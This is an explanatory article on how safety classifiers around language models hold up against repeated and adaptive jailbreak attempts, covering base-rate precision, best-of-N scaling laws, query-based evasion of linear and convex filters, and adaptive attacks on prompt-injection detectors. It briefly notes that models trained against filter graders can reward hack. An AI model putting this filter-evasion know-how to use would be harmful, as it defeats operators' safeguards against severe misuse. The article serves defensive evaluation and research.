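# How safety classifiers hold up when users and models search for ways past them

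## How a filter gates a generative model, and what pushes against it

A safety classifier, or filter, is a machine-learning model that scores text for harm and blocks whatever scores too high. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use filters to check the model's input, its output, or both. The models are also trained to refuse dangerous requests, but users regularly get around that training with jailbreaks, which are any methods of getting an answer that the safeguards should block. Companies use filters as a second barrier, mainly against rare and severe misuse, such as seeking help with chemical weapons or with breaking into computer networks.

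A classifier-gated pipeline consists of a generative model and the filters that its inputs and outputs must pass. It can look very safe on the day of its release, but how long it stays safe depends on what happens when a person or an automated procedure tries many versions of a request or an answer and keeps the ones that pass.

### The path of one request

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that the AI company Anthropic built for its Claude models, with one filter for the user's input and another for the model's output. A user's question goes first to the input filter, a language model fine-tuned solely to score inputs for harm. If the score is low, the generative model starts to write its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. After every token, the output filter estimates from the text so far how likely the finished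 answer is to be harmful, and the pipeline cuts the answer off if the estimate crosses a set level. Users read the text as it appears, so the pipeline cannot take back a sentence it has already shown.

The connections between these parts can fail even when the filters work. During a public test of an early version, an implementation error let through up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer. One tester's report looked like a complete break of the system until Sharma and colleagues traced it to that error.

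When a filter flags a request, the pipeline either refuses it or hands it to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how, when a filter blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, a public model released in June 2026, the user gets a notice and the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. By August, Opus 5 had taken over that role for biology, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reported that some prompts flagged during outside testing went to the weaker model and others were refused. A notice or refusal helps honest users, but it also gives anyone searching for a way past the filter a reliable signal that the last attempt failed.

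### Score, threshold and the two kinds of error

A filter gives each piece of text x a score s(x), and the pipeline blocks x when s(x) is at least a threshold t. The filter's false positive rate is the share of harmless traffic it blocks, and its miss rate is the share of harmful traffic it lets through. Lowering t reduces misses but adds false positives, and raising t does the reverse, so changing t alone can't improve both rates.

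In practice, operators start by deciding how many false positives they will accept. Sharma and colleagues capped the added false positives at 0.5% on longer exchanges from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and at 5% on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. They then chose the pair of input and output thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while staying within these caps and one other. The caps matter a great deal, since an early prototype that put robustness first refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. A later version added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, but it covered only chemical weapons, and its designers had changed the training data as well as the thresholds.

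Some operators deliberately block requests that are probably harmless but close to dangerous ones. Anthropic calls this band of requests a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets only into this band yields little of use to an attacker, but the margin can also block a lot of harmless requests. Fable 5 came out with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic later rewrote the rules behind the biology filter and retrained it, which cut the hand-overs by about 85% in the company's tests. Retraining can in principle reduce both missed attacks and false alarms, because it changes how the filter ranks texts. Moving the threshold can't do this, since it only changes the cutoff on the same ranking.

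### A million requests a day

Small error rates can mislead when harmful requests are rare. If a service gets a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, a filter that wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless requests and misses 5% of harmful ones would block about 500 harmless requests and 95 harmful ones each day.

| | Filter blocks | Filter lets through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 999,900 harmless requests | about 500 | about 999,400 |
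| 100 harmful requests | 95 | 5 |

Of roughly 595 blocks, 95 are correct, or about one in six. The figure of 100 attacks is an assumption, but the error rates are close to published ones. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic for Anthropic's second generation of filters, and Anthropic says the first generation stopped 95% of attacks. No single filter has produced both figures, so the example is only an illustration.

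The general rule comes from Bayes' theorem. If p is the share of harmful requests, m the miss rate and f the false positive rate, then the share of blocks that are correct, called precision, is

p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f].

Because p is so small, the result depends mostly on f. Even a filter that missed nothing would be right in only one block out of six, while halving the false positive rate would raise the figure to more than one in four. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson did the same calculation for a small computer network with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised one false alarm per 100,000 records, 66% of its alarms would be correct. Catching only 70% of the intrusions would lower that figure to 58%, whereas raising the false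 alarm rate to one per thousand records would lower it to about 2%.

Newer detectors also raise many false alerts when attacks are rare. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors meant to spot when an attacker has taken over an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. One detector ranked a random attack above a random harmless session 88% of the time, but with attacks in 2% of sessions, it raised about 12 false alerts for every true one. Its precision, the share of alerts that were real attacks, varied between 4% and 12% when only the proportion of harmless sessions resembling attacks changed.

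Axelsson worried that false alarms would teach a security officer to ignore real ones. No officer reviews the alarms when a filter blocks automatically, so false positives affect users instead, by blocking their harmless requests. This keeps an operator from simply lowering the threshold. In the example, a false positive rate ten times higher would block some 5,000 harmless requests a day to catch at most five more harmful ones. Five misses a day would be tolerable if the people behind the other 95 harmful requests gave up when blocked, but not all of them do.

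### Who searches, and what they can observe

Many users keep trying after a filter blocks them. Optimization pressure is any process that tries many candidates and keeps those that pass the filter, and a pipeline faces it from three sources.

When the filter blocks a question, users look for a wording that passes and try again, whatever their motive. If every blocked user in the example retried once, about five in six retries would come from users with harmless requests.

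Software can search for ways past a filter, without being limited by human patience, by generating thousands of candidates, comparing the results and varying the best ones.

The third source of pressure on the filter is the developer's own use of it. A company may train a generative model on answers that a filter has passed, or generate several answers and keep the one with the lowest harm score. This can select answers that the filter misjudges, even if nobody intends harm. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warn that classifiers used as automatic graders are open to reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without the quality that the score should measure.

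How fast any of these searches goes depends on what it gets back from each try. Nasr and colleagues separate three levels of access:

- With full access to the internals, the searcher holds the filter's parameters and can compute which small change to a text would move the score the most.
- With access to scores, the searcher sends texts and receives numbers, and so can tell a near miss from a hopeless try.
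- With access to final outputs only, the searcher learns that the pipeline blocked the request or did not, and reads the answer if one came.

A person at a chat window normally sees only the filter's verdict. A program may have more access. If the filter's parameters are public, the program can run a private copy and inspect its internals, while a commercial service may return a score or only a verdict. A training procedure usually has the score because the developer owns the filter, and it also has the internals if the developer passes the training signal through the filter.

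Knowledge of a filter's design is separate from feedback. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's knowledge, goals and capabilities. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017, dating from 2014) divides that knowledge into the training data, the features the classifier uses, the learning algorithm, the final parameters and the feedback from queries. It advises designers to assume that little of this will stay secret. Sharma and colleagues partly did this when they described their pipeline's architecture to the people they had invited to break it.

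### Why ordinary accuracy says little about accuracy under search

The 5% miss rate used in the calculation for the million requests is an average over harmful requests that the tester gathered beforehand, not a constant. Ordinary testing assumes that future traffic will resemble those requests. Biggio and colleagues call this the stationarity assumption and point out that an adversary deliberately breaks it. A filter with an average miss rate of 5% may stop most kinds of harmful request every time but miss a few kinds nearly always. A searcher who has seen the first kinds fail moves on to the others, so the average no longer describes the requests the filter receives.

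Their example from biometrics shows how far an error rate can move without any change to the system. They simulated a check that combined a face scan with a fingerprint, at a threshold that let in 0.1% of impostors under ordinary testing. The same check let in 10% of impostors who had a perfect copy of the right person's face, and about 70% of those who had a perfect copy of the fingerprint. Legitimate users passed exactly as often as before. They concede that assuming perfect copies may be too pessimistic. Similarly, an operator who watches only a safety filter's refusal rate on harmless traffic may see a steady number while the miss rate climbs.

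Filters that are about equally accurate on ordinary data can also differ widely in how well they withstand attack. Biggio and colleagues trained eight spam filters on 10,000 emails, using two learning algorithms and four vocabulary sizes, and tested them on the next 10,000. Without an attack, the eight performed almost alike. The researchers then let a simulated spammer with complete knowledge of each filter alter more and more words per message, and the filters' performance declined at very different rates. A logistic regression with a 20,000-word vocabulary performed best throughout the attack, but all eight filters were useless by the time the spammer could alter 50 words per message.

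Many developers test against attacks, but often use a fixed list of known ones. Such a static test shows whether a filter stops attacks that other people have already found, which helps developers check that a new version has not reopened an old gap. Testing with adaptive attacks, which the attacker adjusts to the particular defence, shows whether someone can find a new way through. The two results can differ widely. In a standard static benchmark, 2% of attacks succeeded against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore malicious instructions hidden in the material it works on. Nasr and colleagues ran a search adapted to the model in the same setting and succeeded in 96% of cases.

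Adaptive tests remain uncommon in some parts of the field. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of agent-monitoring detectors and found that only one included adaptive attackers. They also assumed an attacker who does not adapt in their own experiments. Sharma and colleagues replayed prompts from their public test against an improved filter and got a lower success rate, but cautioned that nobody had designed those prompts to beat the new filter.

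### Degradation as a curve

How well a filter holds up under search depends on how hard the attacker tries, so describing it takes a curve rather than a single percentage. Let A(E) be the attack success rate at effort E, meaning the share of harmful goals for which an attacker who uses at most E gets a harmful answer. Against a fixed filter, raising the limit on effort never lowers A, since the attacker doesn't have to use all of it. A static test gives a point near the low-effort end of the curve. Nasr and colleagues tested the high-effort end. They gave the attacker ample computing power and said they wanted to learn whether a defence breaks, not how hard it is to break.

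Most of the disagreement about filters is over how to judge one that stops attackers with few resources but not those with many. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence should not count as secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of processors can break it in 24 hours. That is right for attackers who have the cluster and the skill to use it. For those who have neither, a filter still offers protection if the curve of attack success against effort rises slowly, even if it ends near 100%. Degradation can therefore refer to either of two changes. An attacker can move along the curve by putting in more effort, or the whole curve can shift because a technique becomes public or the operator retrains the filter.

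Studies measure the horizontal axis in attempts, queries, hours or dollars, and these units do not convert neatly into one another. An attempt is a separate try at one harmful goal. Queries are all the messages the attacker sends, including those that only probe the filter. Automated attacks can send a great many, and Nasr and colleagues cite one well-known method that makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to produce a single short string. Human experts send far fewer, so their effort is better counted in hours, but hours are hard to measure. Sharma and colleagues estimated 4,720 hours from usage logs, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and noted that relying on the testers' own reports may have inflated the figure. Dollars can mean the cost of computing or the bounty a company offers for a working jailbreak, and the bounty may be well above or below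 what the work cost.

The last unit, calendar time, counts the days from release to the first known break, regardless of who did the work or how much they spent. It was short for Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026. By June 12, the US government knew of a report in which Amazon researchers had got past the model's filters. Anthropic says they got only as far as the safety margin.

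## Why repeated attempts wear down a fixed filter

The relationship between effort and attack success is easiest to calculate for the crudest search, in which an attacker learns nothing from a failure and simply tries again. Each attempt has some chance of getting through, so an attacker who makes enough of them will probably succeed even though the filter doesn't weaken.

### One harmful goal

Let p now stand for the chance that a single attempt at one harmful goal succeeds (in the calculation for the million requests it was the share of harmful traffic). An attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others, then all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The attacker therefore gets at least one harmful answer with probability

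1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting past the filter, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% after 100 attempts and 99.996% after 1,000. The chance that every attempt has failed halves every 69 attempts.

If an attacker makes 1,000 attempts, keeping their overall chance of success to 10% requires a per-attempt success rate, p, of about 0.01%. A rate that low is hard to confirm. A tester who sees no success in n attempts can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3/n, so confirming a rate of 0.01% would take about 30,000 failed attempts in a row at the same goal.

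### Goals of unequal difficulty

An attack success rate is an average over many goals, and p differs between them, just as a filter's miss rate differs between kinds of request. The attack success rate after k attempts per goal is then

A(k) = 1 − E[(1 − p)^k],

where E means the average over goals. For any k above one, this is lower than it would be if every goal had the same average p. The easy goals fall early, and further attempts on them add nothing to the total, while the goals that remain are harder than average.

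How much lower depends on how p varies. A convenient choice is the Beta distribution, a standard family for quantities between 0 and 1, whose density is proportional to p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1) and whose average is α/(α + β). The parameter α controls how many goals have a p close to zero, with a small α meaning many. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^k only raises its second exponent, so the average has an exact solution. The share of goals that survive k attempts is

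S(k) = Γ(α + β)Γ(β + k) / [Γ(β)Γ(α + β + k)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For large k this is close to a constant times k^(−α), which is a power law. Under a power law, doubling the number of attempts always cuts the survivors by the same factor, so the next halving takes longer than the last.

With α = 1 and β = 99, the gamma functions cancel, leaving a surviving share of 99/(99 + k) and a success rate of k/(99 + k). The table compares this case with a uniform p of 1% and with a more unequal Beta distribution.

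| Attempts per goal | p is 1% for every goal | Beta(1, 99) | Beta(0.1, 9.9) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 50% | 22% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 91% | 37% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 99% | 50% |

A static test with one attempt per goal would give all three the same score. In the Beta(1, 99) case, after k failed attempts at a goal, the next attempt has on average a 1/(100 + k) chance of success. This chance is 1% at the start, 0.5% after 100 failures and about 0.09% after 1,000. It drops even though the filter stays the same, because the easier goals tend to succeed early and leave the harder ones.

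### What the hard tail means for a defender

The goals with a p close to zero form the hard tail, and they determine the shape of the curve at high effort. In the Beta(1, 99) case, about 9% of goals have a p below 0.1%. An attacker who wants a specific one of these faces a long search, while one who would accept any harmful answer can get it quickly by trying the easy goals. An operator therefore needs to know which goals are in the tail, because the average curve can rise slowly even when the most dangerous requests are among the easy ones.

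The same reasoning applies to a second barrier. Suppose a model without a filter follows the Beta(1, 99) curve, and the operator adds an output filter that misses 5% of harmful answers at random, whatever the goal. Each goal's success rate per attempt, p, falls to a twentieth of what it was. Because the rates are small, k attempts now succeed on about as many goals as k/20 did before. Half the goals are reached after roughly 2,000 attempts instead of 100, and the shape of the curve doesn't change. If the same 5% of misses all fell on a few goals, the filter would block every harmful answer for the other goals and none for those few.

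### The measurements of 2024

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured such curves on the leading models of the time. They sent each of 159 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, in up to 10,000 randomly varied forms until the model gave a harmful answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain form. The rate rose to 41% within 100 varied attempts and 78% within 10,000. At 10,000 attempts, it was 89% for GPT-4o, 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 52% for a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breaking, a defence built into the model itself. The later conference version reports that the method also got past reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1.

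These percentages are history, since newer models have replaced all of those tested. They also mostly measure refusal training, not separate filters. Hughes and colleagues switched off Gemini's optional safety filter, reasoning that an attacker would do the same. What researchers still argue about is the shape of the curves, which Hughes and colleagues fitted with

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b),

where ASR is the attack success rate, N the number of attempts, and a and b constants for each model. When ASR is close to 1, −log(ASR) nearly equals the surviving share, so the law then matches the Beta result, with b in the place of α.

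Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, list fitted values of b from 0.26 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.49 for GPT-4o mini. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a is 3.44 and b is 0.31, which gives success rates of 44% at 100 attempts and 82% at 10,000, close to the measured 41% and 78%. If the same trend continued, success would reach 95% only at around 700,000 attempts.

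Hughes and colleagues also used the law to predict, from the first 1,000 attempts, the success rate at 10,000 attempts for text and at 7,200 for images and speech. Their average error was 4.6 percentage points, and their forecasts were consistently too low for the models that ended with the highest success rates.

Much of the success was luck, since text that had already worked drew a harmful answer only about 30% of the time when the researchers sent it again. Repeating a plain request 500 times gained little at a sampling temperature of zero, the setting that makes the model's answers least random.

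More attempts also give the judge more chances to mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one. If it mislabels 0.1% of harmless answers, then by the formula for repeated attempts, it will have credited the attacker with 63% of the goals after 1,000 attempts at each, even if no answer was harmful. Hughes and colleagues read every flagged answer themselves for this reason. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests seemed to succeed on 100% of goals when the check looked only for refusal phrases, 50% when a stricter automated judge evaluated the answers, and 42% in an informal manual review.

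### Where a power law could come from

The fitted power law was puzzling because the formula for a single goal predicts that the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, which is much faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the HarmBench requests one by one and found that this chance did shrink exponentially for each request, and that the power law appeared only in the average across requests.

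They then proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of goals near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). The informal reason is that after k attempts, most goals with p well above 1/k have been achieved, so the remaining goals are roughly those with p below 1/k. With that density, their share of all goals is proportional to k^(−b).

The explanation also accounts for the ordinary Llama 3 8B, an exception where success had risen faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that every request had succeeded against this model within the permitted attempts, which left no tail of hard requests. They also found the power law in data on small language models repeatedly attempting 128 mathematics problems, so it is not specific to safety.

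It is less clear why real goals have this distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that benchmark designers deliberately choose problems with a spread of difficulty, and that researchers pay more attention to data that form a neat line. If so, the exponent would depend as much on the choice of requests as on the model. A finding by Hughes and colleagues is consistent with this. They ranked the requests by how many attempts each had taken, and the rankings for most pairs of models correlated at 0.6 to 0.8, so some requests were hard for almost every model. The correlations were only 0.3 to 0.5 for the model with circuit breaking, which suggests that a different kind of defence can change which requests are hard.

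Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that fitting a straight line to the early part of a curve is a poor way to find the exponent. The points all come from the same samples, so their errors are correlated, and some datasets may follow no power law at all. Even where one exists, it may appear only after many attempts. If the surviving share were 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.2, for example, the first term would dominate for the first few attempts, but the second would account for nearly all survivors at 1,000. Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a Beta distribution to the counts of successes and failures, and take most of their samples from the hardest problems, since these determine the tail.

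Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied a similar fit to three attack methods, two models and two automated judges in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which assumes each request's true success rate equals its observed rate, was off by 12.04 points. Its error is larger because it assumes a request with no success in 100 attempts will never succeed, when many such requests have a few-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding on each attempt.

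Their data also show that first-attempt success rates can be misleading. Of two attacks on GPT-4.1 mini, the one with the lower success rate on the first attempt was ahead by the fifteenth, and at 1,000 attempts it led by 93% to 75%. Feng and colleagues say that risk grows rapidly when α is small, but their formula implies that a small α means many very hard goals and slow growth, as in the last column of the table above.

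### The dispute over the shape of the curve

In 2026 researchers began to dispute whether the curve is a power law at all. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, reported that a strong attack can turn slow, power-law growth into exponential growth. They write the surviving share for large k as

C k^(−ν) e^(−μk),

where e^(−μ) is the highest probability of a safe answer that any request approaches. If some requests come arbitrarily close to perfect safety, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If even the safest request keeps some minimum chance of an unsafe answer, the exponential factor eventually takes over.

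Even a low minimum chance of success per attempt makes a large difference. Suppose every attempt in the Beta(1, 99) example had an additional 0.1% chance of getting through by some other route, the same for all goals. The surviving share would drop from 9% to 3.3% at 1,000 attempts, and from about 1% to less than one in a million at 10,000. In experiments by Halder and colleagues, the small model Llama 3.2 3B clearly departed from a power law under attack, while a stronger model they call GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed close to one.

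*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) rejects the fixed power law and offers another reason for the exponential turn. The main long-range test used up to 10,000 randomly varied attempts at each of 400 harmful requests, on two small open models. Under a power law, the exponent would settle at a constant value, but it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of levelling off.

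Biroli's explanation is that p is log-normal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. Extremely hard goals are then rarer than under any Beta distribution, and the exponent keeps rising slowly with more attempts. Biroli fitted this distribution to the first 100 attempts and used it to predict the surviving share at 10,000. The predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while the Beta fit of Feng and colleagues was off by a factor of 1.7 on one model and nearly 2 on the other.

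Biroli attributes the exponential turn to the size of the benchmark. Every finite list has a hardest request. Once an attacker has made enough attempts to break even that one, it accounts for almost all of the surviving share, so the overall curve becomes exponential, as the curve for a single request always is. Biroli checked this by drawing random subsets of the 400 requests, and the turn came later for larger subsets. It also depended on the judge. For one model, the turn came between roughly 100 and 1,000 attempts under a lenient judge, but beyond the experiment's 10,000 attempts under a stricter one.

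Biroli is right that any finite list without a perfectly safe request must eventually turn exponential, so a turn in the data does not prove the minimum risk that Halder and colleagues describe. To show such a minimum, they would have to lengthen the list of requests and find that the turn stayed in the same place. But Biroli has not shown that their result is an artefact. Halder and colleagues used attack text optimised to push a model towards unsafe answers, which could raise p for every request at once. Biroli used random variations and states that the statistical model does not cover attacks that improve step by step.

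Biroli tested only open models with at most 9 billion parameters, and a human audit found that only 14% of the answers flagged by the main judge were really harmful. The forecasts held up when Biroli repeated the analysis with a stricter judge, whose flags were right 79% of the time, so the finding about the shape is more reliable than the absolute rates.

*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* fits a saturating exponential to success across four kinds of attack. But the curve relates success to the attacker's computing resources, so it doesn't establish how success grows with the number of independent attempts.

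The choice between these curves matters to an operator mostly when forecasting results at ten or a hundred times the tested effort. On one of Biroli's two models, the Beta and log-normal fits were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts and diverged only when fewer than one request in a thousand survived. Biroli also concludes that, for the same typical difficulty, a wide spread in difficulty between goals gives an attacker more successes at low effort and fewer at high effort, so the better design depends on how persistent designers expect attackers to be.

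### Where the formula stops holding

Real attempts are seldom independent. A user who rewords a request only slightly tends to get the same result each time, so a hundred such attempts may be equivalent to only a few independent ones. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts. Kazdan and colleagues exclude this adaptive search from their method because it breaks their assumption of a fixed p. Even the 2024 data are not fully independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the experimenters sampled in batches of 60 and stopped at the first success, which may have distorted the fitted exponents.

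The formula also treats every attempt as an independent random trial, but a filter with fixed parameters can be deterministic. Resending an identical request to such an input filter doesn't help the attacker, because the score will be the same. Results can still vary because the attacker changes the wording or because the generative model writes a different answer for the output filter to score. The value p is therefore the share of the attacker's candidates that the filter misjudges, and it changes when the attacker draws candidates from a different source.

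For some goals, the share of attempts that succeed, p, may be exactly zero. The success curve then levels off below 100%, at 80% if a fifth of the goals can't be achieved, whereas the Beta model assumes that every goal is eventually achieved. It is hard to distinguish a p of zero from a very small one by measurement. Under the strictest labels in Biroli's experiment, as many as 43 of the 400 requests never produced a harmful answer, but ten thousand failures in a row show only that p is probably below 0.03%.

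Finally, the formula assumes that the attacker can keep trying. If an operator banned each account after ten failed attempts, an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt would succeed with only 9.6% of accounts, though the attacker could open more.

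## What feedback gives an attacker, and how filters fare in adaptive tests

Feedback can greatly reduce the number of tries an attacker needs. A lock with six dials of ten digits has a million combinations, so a thief who guesses blindly needs about 500,000 tries on average. If each dial clicked at the right digit, 60 tries would always be enough. Attackers who probe a filter usually get more feedback than the first thief but less than the second. They learn that an attempt failed, but not how close it came or which part of it caused the failure. In the early 2000s, researchers began to study how much such partial feedback helps an attacker, using spam filters as their test case.

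### Classification as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes filtering as a game between a filter's designer and an adversary. The designer loses when the filter misclassifies a message, and the adversary gains when a malicious message passes. Each change made to disguise a message reduces that gain, since a heavily altered sales pitch sells less. The adversary's best move is therefore to find the altered version that passes the filter and loses the least value, and to send it if that loss is smaller than what the message would earn.

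Dalvi and colleagues worked out how an adversary can get past naive Bayes, a simple filter that adds up a score for each word and blocks the message if the sum is too high. The adversary has to bring the sum below the threshold while changing the message as little as possible. Finding the exact best set of changes is computationally hard, but finding a close approximation takes little time. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knows all of the other's parameters, so their adversary doesn't need any feedback.

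The filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages when they were unaltered, and all 481 once a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each. A second filter, designed to anticipate this strategy, missed only 93, but the spammer's strategy did not account for the new filter. When the two sides kept adapting to each other, the filter's performance alternated between two levels without settling.

### Learning just enough to evade

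Real attackers seldom know a filter's parameters. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how well an attacker can do when they see only the filter's verdicts. They gave each message x a number a(x), which measures how far it departs from the message the attacker would most like to send. The attacker wants a message that passes and whose a(x) is at most k times the lowest value for any passing message. Lowd and Meek called a type of filter learnable if some method always finds such a message with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the filter's description.

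An attacker can use verdicts to work out the weights of a linear filter, which blocks a message when a weighted sum of its features exceeds a threshold. The attacker starts with one blocked and one passing message and changes features one at a time until the verdict flips, which gives a message near the filter's boundary. The attacker then varies each of the other features and finds the value where the verdict flips again by repeatedly halving the range. Ten verdicts locate that value to within about one part in a thousand of the range, and the value shows how much weight the filter gives the feature. If the features are continuous, the attacker can get as close as desired to the smallest change that gets a message past the filter.

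For yes-or-no features, such as whether a word occurs, Lowd and Meek proved that it can be computationally intractable even to determine whether a given feature ever affects the verdict. Yet if all changes count equally, an attacker can find a message that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes. Evading a filter can thus take much less knowledge than copying it, though this isn't true of every filter. If a filter passes only two messages and the attacker knows one of them, finding the other may take an exponential number of guesses.

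They also tried the method on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the list of words the attacker could change, and the longest run took almost 6.5 million. More than half of the messages found were within 17% of the minimum number of word changes. In 16% of the runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the search could not start because it found no word that changed the verdict on its own.

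### Convex filters, and when queries explode

Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended these results to filters whose blocked region or passing region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. They also skipped the earlier step of estimating the filter's weights and searched directly for an input that passes.

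Suppose the blocked region is convex and the attacker wants to minimize the total change across D features. The inputs with a total change of at most C form a diamond-like shape with 2D corners, each of which changes a single feature. If the filter blocks every corner, it also blocks everything inside the shape because the blocked region is convex, so the attacker needs a total change greater than C. If a corner passes, the attacker has found an input that works with a total change of C. Testing one value of C therefore takes at most 2D queries, and the attacker can then narrow the range of possible values by repeatedly halving it on a logarithmic scale.

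With 100 features and initial upper and lower bounds on the cost that differ by a factor of 1,024, the attacker can get within a factor of two of the minimum in four rounds, using at most 800 queries in total. In a refined version of the method, the number of queries grows more slowly with the precision required, but no method can guarantee success with fewer queries than there are features. If the passing region is the convex one, the number of queries the paper's best method needs grows roughly as the fifth power of the number of features, which is polynomial but already ten billion for 100 features.

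The picture changes if the attacker measures cost as straight-line distance. The set of cheap points is then a ball, which bulges out between the corners, and testing a few directions no longer rules out the rest. To get within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum when the blocked region is convex, any method needs in the worst case at least

[(1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1)]^((D − 2)/2)

queries. For a factor of two (ε = 1), that is about 1.3 million queries with 100 features and more than two trillion with 200. The same family of filters is therefore easy or practically impossible to evade at near-minimal cost, depending on what kind of change the attacker finds expensive.

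All these results assume that the filter stays fixed and always gives the same verdict on the same input, and that the attacker knows the features and can test any combination of their values. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker must send actual emails and may know only some of the features. The assumptions fit a language-model filter even less well, since it computes its features from text inside a neural network, and there is no reason to expect the texts it blocks to form a convex region. The figures of 800 and 1.3 million queries therefore don't carry over to such a filter. The theory still shows that an attacker can get past a filter using only its verdicts, without understanding how it works.

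### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

An attacker who writes text can't move towards a boundary in small, even steps, because a minor rewording may change a model's behaviour a great deal or not at all. Nasr and colleagues write that a bare signal of success or failure would have made their automated search essentially random. That would be close to the blind repetition of the earlier formulas. They therefore gave the search the target's written output and a separate model's rating of each attempt from 1 to 10. Even an attacker who sees only final outputs may thus get much more than one bit of feedback per query.

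"The Attacker Moves Second" (2025) tested 12 published defences with four families of search: gradient methods, which use a model's internals; reinforcement learning, which trains an attacking model on its own results; evolutionary search, in which a language model revises the best earlier attempts; and manual attacks by people. For each defence, it used the methods that seemed most likely to work. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

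Four of the 12 were stand-alone detectors, the design closest to a safety filter. They are meant to catch prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in material an AI agent works on. Three are small fine-tuned language models, and the fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary. The search received each detector's confidence score as well as its verdict. The table shows the results for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with at most 800 queries per scenario.

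| Detector | Success of a fixed attack | Success of adaptive search | Median queries in successful searches | Ordinary tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it, so some of that resistance probably came from blocking harmless material. Protect AI's detector reduced the agent's usefulness just as much and stopped far fewer attacks. A looser threshold might make both more practical, but Nasr and colleagues doubt that either would keep the robustness it has.

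The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of detector. With GPT-5 Mini in place of Gemini, the search succeeded in 75% of cases when there was no detector. Adding PromptGuard left the rate at 75%, while PIGuard lowered it to 49%. The researchers expected a larger budget to raise these rates too.

These figures don't measure how often filters miss dangerous knowledge. A commercial service may not return the confidence scores that the search relied on. Prompt injections are also unusually hard to recognise, because many ask for something ordinary, such as sending an email, which is malicious only because the user didn't want it. A filter that looks for instructions on making a chemical weapon has more evidence in the text itself.

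The human tests were an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that people and the automated search both attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. That comparison favours the humans because it sets a single run of the search against up to several hundred people. If 300 people each had an independent 1% chance in a scenario, at least one would succeed 95% of the time. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

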